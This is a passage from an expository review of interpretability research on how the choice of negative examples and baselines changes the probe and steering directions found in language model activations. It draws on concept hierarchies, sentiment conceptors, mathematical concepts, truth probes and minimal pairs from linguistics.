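Chance explains much of this. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is a sum of n products, each about 1/n in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. These mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 1/√n in size. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs fall between −0.044 and 0.044. Five random points in that many dimensions also almost always form a simplex. They fail to only if they all lie in a flat space of three dimensions or fewer.

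Whitening makes right angles even easier to get. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all the tokens at right angles to each other, and any made-up hierarchy would then pass. The follow-up illustrates this with six letters sorted into "bleggs" and "rubes". It adds the letters' vectors, which breaks one of the predicted relations, but averaging them instead would satisfy every relation. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens, far more than its dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately for that model.

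In another list, of emotion words, joy words scored around 0 on the vector for sadness. Both posts object that opposites should score negative, but on Park and colleagues' definition, every word that isn't a sadness word should score 0 on sadness, whether it is an opposite like "bliss" or an unrelated word like "teapot". The contrast vector, joy minus sadness, represents the opposition between the two and can still steer in either direction. The result doesn't support the theory either, because unrelated words would also score about 0.

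Some of the theory's predictions are easier to satisfy by chance than others. The theory predicts that "animal" is at right angles to "bird minus mammal", but three unrelated vectors would satisfy that too. The parent and child test is harder to pass by chance. If the two vectors are unrelated and equally long, subtracting the parent from the child leaves a vector that points partly away from the parent, with a cosine of −0.71 instead of the predicted 0. The same effect weakens the random-parent control. As Lee and colleagues point out, its cosine differs from 0 largely because the random parent's vector has a length. The held-out words and the independent 70% samples are therefore better evidence than the right angles in the plots.

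### Mathematical structures fail the test

Gangloff ran the parent and child test on concepts whose hierarchy is exact. For example, every field in mathematics is a ring, so a text about fields is also about rings of a particular kind. Each concept had its own collection of texts, so parent and child shared no examples. Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' estimator to two models' activations on texts about 32 structures. This gave 120 pairs, each made up of a structure and a more general one that includes it.

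The cosine that should have been 0 was −0.67 to −0.68 for a structure and its parent, and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of ρ between them, the tested cosine is −√((1 − ρ)/2). By this formula, the cosine between child and parent vectors was about 0.08 to 0.10, and the cosine between vectors for unrelated concepts was about 0.02. The vector for a structure therefore contained very little of its parent's vector.

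This doesn't refute the WordNet result, because Gangloff used activations from whole texts, which the theory doesn't cover, rather than the unembedding vectors of single tokens. Noise may also be partly responsible, since each concept had at most 90 texts and estimation errors push vectors towards right angles even if the true vectors overlap. Still, most people who build probes also start from a modest number of texts, and they can't assume that their vector for a member contains the vector for its category.

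### Word co-occurrence can produce the pattern

The WordNet geometry could be real even if the model has no special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in the WordNet hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They assume that co-occurrence depends only on distance in the hierarchy and decreases exponentially with that distance, then derive the word vectors this would produce in word2vec, an older model that learns from co-occurrence.

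In the idealised version of Nava and Wyart's model, the sibling prediction holds exactly. "Animal" is one step from both "bird" and "fish", so it has the same inner product with each and is therefore at right angles to the difference between them. They also repeated Park and colleagues' parent and child test. The cosine was close to 0 for both the theoretical vectors and Gemma's, but not exactly 0 even in the theoretical model, which has no noise.

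The model also predicts the main ways the vectors vary. The first component depends only on depth in the hierarchy, the next separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Real vectors from word2vec and Gemma matched these predictions much better than the same vectors with the words shuffled, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the pattern.

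All the leading components except the first are contrasts between sibling branches. This fits the contrast view well but doesn't rule out the feature view, because once a researcher has chosen a zero point, the same vectors can be described as a set of features or as a series of contrasts.

### Tests in the middle layers

According to Lee and colleagues, the theory applies to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

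In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested hierarchies in the middle layers, using names that can span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They gave a model text like "Tokyo is part of" and fitted a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" to a later activation for "Japan". Running the map backwards gave a direction for things that are part of Japan. They did this in four models and five domains, including places, people and organisms.

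In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent for 75% of test items, compared with 40% for directions made by averaging the children's activations. To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the direction for one parent, such as France, and added the direction for another, such as Germany. The new parent then outscored the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size.

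Both tests compare parents with each other, so anything the parents' directions have in common cancels out. They show that the middle layers contain usable contrasts between siblings, but they can't show that "part of Japan" has its own vector in the sense defined by Park and colleagues.

Another test is more relevant to the claim about categories. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China shouldn't change its region or continent. In edits of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, region and continent each kept the top score 85% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the country itself changed in only 42% of cases, and an edit that has no effect also leaves the region and continent unchanged.

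Moving Tokyo from Japan to France, by contrast, should also change its region and continent. When the researchers made such edits using only the country directions, the new region outscored the old one in 56% of cases, and the new continent outscored the old one in 63%. A country's direction therefore seems to carry some information about its continent, much as the feature view predicts, though the results varied across models and domains.

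A concept can also lack a good direction because the researcher chose the wrong contrast. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% in one of the middle layers. Colour can be worked out from whose piece it is and whose turn it is, so the network contained the information, but "black" was a poor candidate for a direction.

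### What this means for cat against dog

Park and colleagues' theory predicts that a cat-minus-dog vector should have only a small component along the "animal" direction, and so do explanations based on word co-occurrence and chance. The four-feature example was realistic in giving the dog probe no weight on the animal feature.

It is less clear whether "cat" has a vector that stays the same whichever negatives a researcher picks from outside the animal category. The WordNet tests suggest that broad noun categories come close to this at the output, but the evidence for whole texts in the middle layers is mixed. Park and colleagues' tests also did not include a vector for "cat" or "dog", because they kept only categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary. The narrowest categories in their animal branch were groups such as carnivores and perching birds.

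## Experiments that keep the concept and change the comparison

Experiments on sentiment, mathematical concepts, truth and correct answers come closer than the tests on word hierarchies to showing how far a direction moves when a researcher keeps the positive set and picks different negatives. We know from the algebra that a difference of means shifts by the gap between the two negative averages, but not whether that shift is large enough in a real model to change the conclusions someone would draw from the probe. Most of these experiments changed something else along with the negatives, so it isn't always clear what caused the result.

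### Sentiment against its opposite and against neutral text

*The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) compares two kinds of negative example for finding a direction for positive sentiment, using sentences written for the purpose. The positive example is "I found the film wonderfully engaging". Its opposite is "I found the film painfully dull", and the neutral alternative is "I watched the film in the evening". The paper follows *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, which appeared in May.

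The May and November papers use "bipolar" and "unipolar" in conflicting senses. In the May paper, the positive-minus-negative vector is "unipolar" because adding it pushes text towards one pole only. In the November paper, that same contrast between positive and negative is "bipolar", and the contrast between positive and neutral is "unipolar". Calling them the "opposite contrast" and the "neutral contrast" avoids the confusion.

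In the May paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, on positive and negative prompts. They counted a win when a classifier scored the steered reply higher than the unsteered one for the relevant sentiment.

| Steering method | Win rate, positive prompts | Win rate, negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Add positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
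| Add negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor fitted to both poles | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The first two rows show that an opposite contrast pushes every reply the same way, so it helps at one pole and hurts at the other. The researchers wanted to make a reply more opinionated in whichever direction it already leaned, so they also tried averaging the positive and negative sentences together and subtracting the average of other sentences. This vector won 56% of the time on a larger set of 500 prompts, compared with 68% for the conceptor, but they did not split those results by pole. They describe the subtracted sentences as random in one place and neutral in another, which would be two different contrast classes.

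A conceptor is a filter rather than a single direction. It finds the axes along which the training activations vary and multiplies an activation's component on each axis by r/(r + λ), where r is the variance along that axis and λ is a constant the researcher chooses. With λ = 1, an axis with variance 9 keeps 90% of its component, and one with variance 0.1 keeps about 9%. The conceptor in the table did well on positive prompts but scored 0.48 on negative ones, so it beat the unsteered model less than half the time there.

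The November experiment compares the two contrasts more directly. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts (sentiment, political leaning and depression), with two kinds of neutral sentence per concept and five models, for a total of 30 conditions. The main method takes the difference between an activation and a center point, filters it through the conceptor, and adds the result back, so the vector it adds depends on the activation. This should make sentences on the positive side of the center more positive and those on the negative side more negative. The center is halfway between the averages of the two sets used for fitting, so it also depends on the negative set.

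They scored the edited activations with a separate classifier trained to distinguish the two poles. The table gives the average change in the classifier's standardized score towards the correct pole. The last column for each contrast counts the conditions in which both poles became stronger.

| Method | Opposite contrast: positive, other pole | Both stronger | Neutral contrast: positive, other pole | Both stronger |
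|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the mean difference | +0.294, −0.294 | 0 of 30 | +0.055, −0.055 | 0 of 30 |
| Amplify along the mean difference | +0.134, +0.145 | 30 of 30 | +0.042, −0.024 | 4 of 30 |
| Amplify with a 20-axis conceptor | +0.030, +0.032 | 30 of 30 | +0.018, −0.008 | 7 of 30 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the method, since adding the same vector to every activation changes every score by the same amount. The neutral conceptor succeeded seven times, all for depression. It failed in all ten sentiment conditions, each time making the negative sentences less negative.

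A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for sentiment and one for how much opinion the sentence expresses. Positive sentences average (1, 2), negative ones (−1, 2) and neutral ones (0, 0). Contrasting positive with neutral sentences gives the direction (1, 2) and a center at (0.5, 1). A typical negative sentence is at (−1.5, 1) relative to that center, and its product with the direction is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5. This is above zero only because the sentence is opinionated, but it puts the sentence on the positive side, so amplification moves it towards positive sentiment. Contrasting positive with negative sentences gives the direction (2, 0) instead. Opinion cancels, so amplification makes the same sentence more negative.

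Adding negative sentences to the positive set did not fix the comparison with neutral sentences. Amplifying along the mean difference between the pooled set and the neutral sentences did not strengthen both the positive and negative poles in any of the 30 conditions. In 119 of 120 fits, the averages of both poles were on the same side of the center. The resulting direction mostly measures whether a sentence expresses an opinion, so it can't push positive and negative sentences apart.

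These results have some limits. The scoring classifier was trained on positive against negative, which favors a direction fitted to the same contrast. The 30 conditions are not independent, because each opposite fit appears twice, once with each neutral set as part of the calibration. A condition counted as a success if both average changes were detectably above zero, however small. A separate test on generated text did not include filters fitted to a neutral contrast, so we don't know whether the difference between the contrasts would show up in what the models write.

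The choice of negatives also affects whether a direction carries over to new topics. Using the same data, the researchers computed a direction from some topics and measured how much of the same contrast it captured on others. For a single direction, this is the squared cosine between it and the direction computed from the other topics. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, the left-minus-right direction captured only 6% of the left-minus-right difference on new topics, while the left-minus-neutral direction captured 65% of the left-minus-neutral difference.

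The neutral contrast may have found a direction that tracks whether the writer takes a side, rather than a better political direction. In the paper's examples, the left-wing and right-wing sentences both contain the words "I favor", and the neutral ones don't. A direction that tracks taking a side would carry over very well but reveal little about which side the writer takes. In Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, adding the left-minus-neutral vector even moved the classifier's score slightly towards the right.

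The type of neutral sentence mattered too, so calling a negative set "neutral" doesn't fully describe it either. For positive sentiment, the figure in Gemma-2-2B-IT was 37% with plain descriptions such as the one about watching a film in the evening, and 76% with sentences such as "I had no strong feelings about the film". One possible reason is that the second kind repeats similar wording across topics, which the direction could easily capture.

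Negative examples can also affect a conceptor without being among the sentences it filters. In the May paper, the ten main axes of activations from both poles captured at least 95% of the positive-minus-negative vector in the Gemma models, while the axes from one pole captured about 10%. This suggests that a conceptor needs examples from both poles. In the November paper, the 20 main axes from both poles captured 75.5% of the sentiment difference on held-out reviews in Gemma-2-2B-IT, against 52.3% for positive sentences alone. But measuring the positive sentences from a center based on both poles raised their figure to 78.1%, so the negative sentences helped by setting the center, much as they do in a difference of means.

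### Mathematical concepts against different baselines

A concept such as "ring" or "proof by induction" has no opposite, so anyone who wants a direction for it has to choose a wider baseline. Gangloff assembled 201 mathematical concepts and had a language model write as many as 90 short texts about each. Gangloff told the model not to name the concept, but the name appeared in 38% of the texts. Gangloff then ran the texts through other models and read the activation at each text's last token.

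For 136 of the concepts, Gangloff built five versions of the vector from the same positive texts. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The first column of figures is the AUROC for separating a concept's own texts from texts about all the other concepts. The second is the chance that texts about a structure (such as a field) score higher on its more general parent (such as a ring) than on an unrelated structure.

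| Vector | Own texts against others | Parent against unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Concept minus non-mathematical texts | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Concept minus generic mathematics | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the "mathematics" direction removed | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Concept minus generic mathematics, with the ten main components removed | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Concept minus the average over all concepts | 0.75 | 0.90 |

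The first baseline consisted of texts on subjects such as history, cooking and law. Subtracting it left a general mathematics component in the vectors, which had an average cosine of 0.71 to 0.74 with a general "mathematics" direction. That component helps distinguish texts about rings from recipes, but not from texts about graphs.

The generic mathematics baseline should have fixed this, but it helped only partly. Vectors for different concepts still shared a large component, which is why their cosines were so high. Steering at a very high strength with these vectors made the model write long strings of connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let", which made up 94% of the words. The concept texts apparently read more like step-by-step derivations than the baseline texts did, so subtracting the baseline left some of that style in every concept's vector. Subtracting the average over all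 concepts removes it, because the texts about all the concepts share the style.

The 0.90 in the last row also depends on the choice of negatives in the test. An unrelated structure is usually much further from "field" in the web of definitions than "ring" is, so the vectors could score well just by reflecting how close two topics are. Gangloff therefore compared more distant ancestors of a structure with unrelated structures the same number of steps away. The AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55 across four models, about what guessing would give. The vectors reflected how closely two concepts are related but not which one includes the other.

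### Telling instances from non-instances

Even the vectors with the best baseline failed a more practical test, which checked whether they score examples of a concept higher than non-examples. The integers under addition are an abelian group, meaning that the order in which we combine two elements doesn't matter. The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group that is not abelian. If the vector for "abelian group" captures the concept, it should give the integers a higher score. Gangloff tested structures in algebra, topology and graph theory this way, using texts about the objects, statements such as "x is an abelian group", and questions. The average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.67, depending on the model, the layer and the kind of text.

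Gangloff then built a new vector from questions of the form "Is x a c? Answer yes or no." For each structure c, the positive examples were objects that are instances of c, and the negative examples were objects from the same branch of mathematics that are not. Gangloff took the activation from the last token of the object's name, which comes before the structure in the question. On objects not used to fit it, the vector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 on the questions and 0.73 to 0.89 on texts about the objects.

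Gangloff changed the negatives, the texts and the reading position at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the negatives, and he suggests testing every combination of the three choices. The negatives are a plausible cause, since non-instances are much closer to the question at issue than an average over all of mathematics, but another of the vectors gives a reason to doubt that they were enough. It was also made by subtracting non-instances from instances, but it used the statements, read at their last token. On the texts about objects, it reached only 0.55 to 0.76, which is a much smaller gain, or none.

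The question vector is also unreliable on especially close comparisons. Gangloff picked six of these, such as the integers against the rearrangements of three objects for "abelian group". On the texts about these objects, the question vector got at most two of the six right. It may be tracking a property that instances of the concept usually have, such as being a familiar system of numbers, and that property would not separate the most similar objects.

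Gangloff trained another probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones, leaving out all statements about one structure at a time. The probe was then tested on separating true statements about the left-out structure from near misses, which are false statements about an object that belongs to the structure's parent, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian. Its AUROC was about 0.85 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. The models therefore did have the information, and the concept vectors failed because of how Gangloff had constructed them.

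### A comparison with counting words

A negative set can also be so easy that a probe can succeed without the network. Gangloff repeated the experiments with a representation based only on the words in each text. This representation gave more weight to words that were frequent in one text and rare in the others, and was compressed to 512 numbers. Concept vectors built from these numbers in the same way separated a concept's texts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. The vectors built from the models' activations reached only 0.72 to 0.79 over most layers.

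Part of the gap comes from where the activations were read. The word counts used the whole text, while the activations came from one token at the end. Averaging the activations over all the tokens raised the figure to 0.95–0.97, but word counts still did slightly better than any layer. Averaging the model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave about 0.90. A text about rings uses different words from a text about triangles, so separating the two is weak evidence that a direction captures the concept of a ring.

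Negatives that vocabulary cannot separate from the positives make a stricter test. Gangloff grouped texts with about the same word-based score for a concept and measured how well the activations separated positives from negatives within each group. At the last token, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.64, so the activations contained a little information beyond the overall word score. On the true and false statements about objects, the activations did better than word counts. A probe on word counts reached only 0.58 when Gangloff left out one object at a time, because the true and false statements have nearly the same words.

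### Recipes for emotions and character traits

Gangloff subtracts an average over related mathematical concepts, a method borrowed from Sofroniew and colleagues, who subtract an average over 171 emotions. The method is a later form of mean-centring, in which Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on general training text. A baseline that broad leaves "emotion" in every emotion vector and "mathematics" in every mathematical one. In this respect, Jorgensen and colleagues' version is closer to the single-baseline vectors that did poorly in Gangloff's comparison.

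In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied character traits such as sycophancy. They gave a model pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and had it answer the same questions under both. They then averaged the activations over the answers that showed the trait and subtracted the average over those that didn't. This is close to comparing the trait with its opposite, and because both sets of answers respond to the same questions, the subtraction removes much of the subject matter.

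The two recipes therefore give vectors with different meanings. A "happy" vector from the emotion recipe measures happiness relative to a particular list of emotions, so it changes with the list. The sycophancy vector depends on how the model behaves when told not to be sycophantic, but not on which other traits the researchers study. If the model becomes blunt or rude when told this, the vector also reflects that change. Vectors for two undesirable traits could also share something like "following a bad instruction", since this recipe never subtracts an average over traits.

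A recipe that suits one kind of concept may not suit another. Gangloff applied the same recipe to 48 emotions, subtracting the average over all 48, and measured which words each vector made more likely when added to the activations. The emotion's own name had a median rank between 20 and 60 among all the tokens in the vocabulary. For mathematical concepts whose names are not everyday words, the median rank was between about 1,500 and 29,000. Gangloff suggests that an emotion affects the tone of almost any next word, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective. If so, the end of a text is a reasonable place to look for an emotion but a poor one for a mathematical structure.

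Steering results also need a check from outside the model. Gangloff added vectors on simple prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?" The model's own reading of the text moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the concept, but a second language model acting as a judge detected almost no change. When Gangloff instead inserted one sentence about the concept, the reading moved by only 0.15, but the judge did detect the change. A researcher who uses the same vector to steer and to score the results could therefore report an effect that no reader would notice.

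### Statements that are neither true nor false

Many sentences are neither true nor false, and a truth probe will score these too, even though false statements seem the obvious negative set. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined how a truth probe changes when such sentences are moved from one side of the comparison to the other.

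They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some statements without a truth value were about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used made-up names that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." In the baseline, only the true statements were positives, and the negatives were the false, fictional and made-up statements and artificial noise. The researchers then relabeled one group of negatives as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many actually true statements it had accepted before but now rejected.

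Across 21 models, relabeling made-up statements generally disturbed the judgments more than relabeling fictional ones. Changing the prompt instead of a probe showed the same tendency more strongly. In this version, a model was shown 100 statements from one group as things to accept, then asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. Measured by their answers rather than by a probe, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before.

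Relabeling changes both sides of the comparison, so it should move a direction more than dropping the same statements would. Write T for the average of the true statements, S for the group that changes sides, and R for the average of the remaining negatives. If S makes up a share a of the new positive set and made up a share b of the old negative set, a difference of means changes by

a(S − T) + b(S − R).

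The shift is large if the relabeled group lies far from the others and contains many statements. Dies and colleagues used a more elaborate probe than this, but group size could still affect their results. Their city data contain 2,768 true statements, 1,752 statements of the main made-up type and 700 fictional ones. If training keeps those proportions, the made-up statements would form 39% of the new positive set and the fictional ones only 20%. Some of the extra movement in the probes could therefore come from the difference in group size alone. The prompting experiment avoids this problem because it used 100 statements from either group.

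They interpreted the difference as an effect of familiarity, and checked that letter patterns and distances between activations could not fully explain it. Familiarity is a reasonable guess, but fictional and made-up statements differ in other ways. For example, a reader can decide that Bikini Bottom, in its story, is in the Pacific Ocean, but has no basis for a view about Norminsk.

Researchers can avoid labeling these statements true or false by giving them their own class. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes that assign separate probabilities to true, false and neither, so a low score for "true" does not have to mean "false".

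### Correct answers that the model does not expect

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained probes to pick the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. They always used the correct answer as the positive example and a wrong answer as the negative, but varied whether they chose pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer or to the wrong one.

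They estimated this preference by showing the model the question with its options, recording the probability of each option's letter, and averaging over different orders of the options. They trained one probe on pairs in which the model strongly favored the correct answer (the aligned pairs) and another on pairs in which it strongly favored the wrong one (the conflicting pairs). At test time, they applied each probe to the activation at the end of every candidate answer and took the highest-scoring answer as the probe's prediction.

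They compared the probes with a baseline, the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of an answer. They tested four models on questions about science, social bias and safety, for twelve combinations of model and topic. Although both probes had learned from correct answers labeled as correct, in all twelve combinations the one trained on aligned pairs beat the baseline and the one trained on conflicting pairs fell below it.

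A calculation with two features shows how this could happen. Suppose being correct moves an answer by 1 along one axis, and being the answer the model ranks first moves it by 3 along another. Aligned pairs give the direction (1, 3), and conflicting pairs give (1, −3). On a typical test question, the model ranks the correct answer first, so it differs from the wrong one by (1, 3). The conflicting probe scores this difference as 1 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −8 and picks the wrong answer. It would do well only on questions that the model gets wrong. An equal mixture of the two kinds of pair would give (1, 0), because the 3 and −3 cancel.

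In this example, there is a direction for correctness, but the conflicting probe still fails because preference has a larger effect. The models may therefore represent correctness despite these results. The results do show that preference was a serious confound, and that choosing only questions a model answers well would hide it. A probe can also fall below the baseline and still beat chance, because the baseline was right 50% to 65% of the time on the science questions, where guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

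Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs in which both answers were wrong, to predict which of the two the model gave a higher probability. On new science questions, the answer the probe scored highest was usually correct.

| Model | Log-probability baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers | Probe trained on pairs with a large gap in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
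| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |

The probes in the last column also learned to rank answers by likelihood, but from pairs where one answer was much likelier than the other. Excluding correct answers from training lowered scores by only one to three percentage points. A probe can therefore look like a good detector of correct answers without training on any, because the model usually prefers the correct answer. The training labels may explain some of the advantage over the baseline, since they came from the model's choices with all the options in view. Those choices may reveal more of the model's knowledge than the probability of an answer's wording does.

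Steering gave a similar result. In Gemma-3-4B, Yu and colleagues made one vector for the social-bias questions and another for the safety questions, each the average difference between correct and wrong answers. They added each vector to the activations on the same kind of question it was made from. Both vectors favored the answer the model already preferred, whether it was correct or wrong.

Yu and colleagues conclude that such directions represent the probability the model assigns to each answer, and that researchers who use them are not probing or steering concepts such as correctness. A defender of truth probes could reply that the answer a model assigns the highest probability is often the one it represents as true. A direction for what the model represents as true would then also reverse on questions where the model is mistaken. The results from probes trained on wrong answers are consistent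 with both views, because a model might represent one wrong answer as more plausible than another as well as assign it a higher probability. A test that separates the views would need cases where a model assigns high probability to an answer it does not represent as true, such as when it is instructed to repeat a common myth.

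## Minimal pairs: from linguistics to model activations

When the positive and negative sets differ in topic, wording or the model's own preferences, those differences can end up in the direction. One way to keep them out is to build the examples in pairs that match in everything except one property. Linguists used a similar method long before anyone probed a neural network. They call two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning a minimal pair, and they use such pairs to work out which sound differences distinguish words in a language. "Pat" and "bat" differ only in their first sound, so the difference between p and b matters in English. Drawing out the vowel in "bit" also changes the sound, but listeners still hear "bit". Which differences matter varies between languages; *Contrast in Phonology, 1867–1967* (Dresher, 2016) mentions two short vowels that distinguish words in Danish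 but not in English.

Dresher points out that a linguist can know that two sounds contrast without knowing in what respect they contrast. At the start of an English word, p differs from b in voicing (the vocal cords vibrate for b) and aspiration (a puff of air follows p). "Pat" and "bat" therefore differ in one sound but in at least two properties of that sound, so a linguist can't determine from this pair alone which property matters.

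### Presence and absence, or two values

In a book published in 1939, the linguist N. S. Trubetzkoy classified the ways sounds can differ. *Contributions of N. S. Trubetzkoy to Phonological Theory* (Dresher, 2019) explains his categories with German examples. In a privative opposition, one sound has a property that the other lacks. For example, b has voicing and p doesn't. In an equipollent opposition, each sound has a property that the other lacks. For example, speakers make p with the lips and t with the tip of the tongue. Trubetzkoy also recognized gradual oppositions, in which the sounds have different degrees of one property.

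A neutral contrast resembles a privative opposition, because a happy sentence has an emotion that an emotionless one lacks. A sibling contrast, such as cat versus dog, is equipollent, because a dog has features of its own and doesn't just lack those of a cat. Happy versus sad is equipollent if sadness is a state in its own right, and gradual if happiness and sadness are points on one scale.

The same two sounds can form different types of opposition in different languages. The sounds p and b differ both in voicing and in how tensely speakers articulate them. In German only the voicing counts, so b is the sound with the extra property. In a language where only tension counts, p has the extra property, and if both count, the opposition is equipollent. Trubetzkoy wrote that the right classification "depends on one's point of view", but that the language's sound system implies the point of view.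 Linguists can look for evidence in how the sounds behave. For example, German speakers pronounce d as t at the end of a syllable.

Subtracting activations provides no evidence of this kind. The vector from emotionless text to happy text is the same whether happiness adds something to a plain sentence or plain, factual prose has a style of its own. A researcher who calls the negative set "neutral" is assuming the first explanation. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues got quite different results from two kinds of neutral sentence, which suggests that at least one of them had properties of its own.

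### One point of grammar at a time

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests language models on English grammar using minimal pairs of sentences, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set covers one point of grammar. A program generated the pairs by filling in templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same length, apart from some multi-word expressions, and differ either in one vocabulary item or in word order.

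A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. GPT-2 was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for individual human raters. The pairing matters because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and its words, so a grammatical sentence about an obscure topic can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about a familiar topic. The templates sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem, because the ungrammatical sentence in the pair is equally odd.

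*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests a similar argument about rare words by rebuilding all 67 sets with common, rare and very rare words. Rarer words made sentences much less probable in every model, but accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower on the very rare versions than on the common ones, so most of the effect of rarity cancelled within pairs. Accuracy fell most where the contrast depends on how a particular word can be used. For example, someone can be "lugged by the gasman" but not "lolled by the gasman". It fell little on contrasts that are visible in the form of the words, such as "this" against "these".

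These tests use only the model's output, so they can miss distinctions present in its activations. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". Early in the training of two models, a linear probe on the activations could distinguish singular from plural subjects, although the models' outputs did not yet reflect the difference.

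### What pairing does to a difference of means

Zeng and colleagues get a direction from minimal pairs by subtracting the negative activation from the positive one within each pair, then averaging the differences. This gives the same vector as subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one, so pairing affects the direction only through the choice of examples.

Suppose that the activation for each sentence is the sum of a part that comes from the edited property and a part that comes from everything else. For pair number i, call the shared part cᵢ, and call the parts for the two versions a and b. Subtracting gives

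(cᵢ + a) − (cᵢ + b) = a − b.

Subtracting one activation from the other in each pair removes what the two share, so the average difference contains only what the edit changed. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch use counterfactual pairs like these to explain what it means for a concept to have a direction.

Without pairs, the shared parts cancel only on average. Suppose a researcher collects 100 happy and 100 sad sentences separately, and a topic feature has a standard deviation of 3 across sentences. The feature's averages over the two sets will typically differ by about 3 × √(2/100) = 0.42 by chance. With pairs, the difference is 0. Pairing helps even more when the topics differ systematically. If the happy sentences are mostly about weddings and the sad ones about funerals, collecting more of both won't remove the difference,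 but writing a happy and a sad version of every sentence will. Pairing also removes differences in length, provided the edit doesn't change the length.

Pairing also removes things the researcher may have wanted. Happy and sad sentences are both emotional, so no number of happy/sad pairs can produce a direction for "emotional". To get one, the researcher needs a third, emotionless version of each sentence. Write H, S and N for the average activations of the happy, sad and neutral versions. Then

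H − N = ½(H − S) + [½(H + S) − N].

The neutral contrast on the left is half of the opposite contrast plus a direction for being emotional, meaning what happy and sad sentences have in common. Happy/sad pairs determine the first term but place no constraint on the second.

The cancellation can be total. Most language models process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. If two sentences are identical until one has "she" and the other "he", their activations before the pronoun are also identical, and subtracting them gives zero. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, therefore had to include the pronoun in the text and read the activation at that token, which also reflects which word the model has just received.

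This is a problem for steering, which has to act before the model writes the pronoun. Drechsel and Herbold also tried gradients, which measure how a small change to the earlier activation would affect the model's prediction of each pronoun. Averaged differences in activations were best for detecting a feature, but averaged differences in these gradients were roughly twice as effective for steering when the researchers also chose the best layer. The position where they read the activations may be part of the reason, but they don't think it fully explains the difference.

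### Clue lists that share some of their words

Probe builders have made minimal pairs by, for example, following a question with "Yes" or "No", or instructing a model to be honest or to deceive. Single words are harder, because it isn't obvious what the two halves of a pair for "bank" should be. *AutoLexSteer* uses two prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues. The clues "money, finance, teller, account" point to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" point to "treasury". Both prompts are about finance, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other should cancel finance and leave what distinguishes a bank from a treasury.

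A language model wrote 500 such pairs of lists for each pair of words, and a series of filters cut them to about 130. Some filters removed lists that contained the answer or a near-synonym, and pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens. Another required a probe to separate the activations for the two kinds of list with an AUROC of at least 0.70. This ensures that the activations differ, but the difference may not be the intended one.

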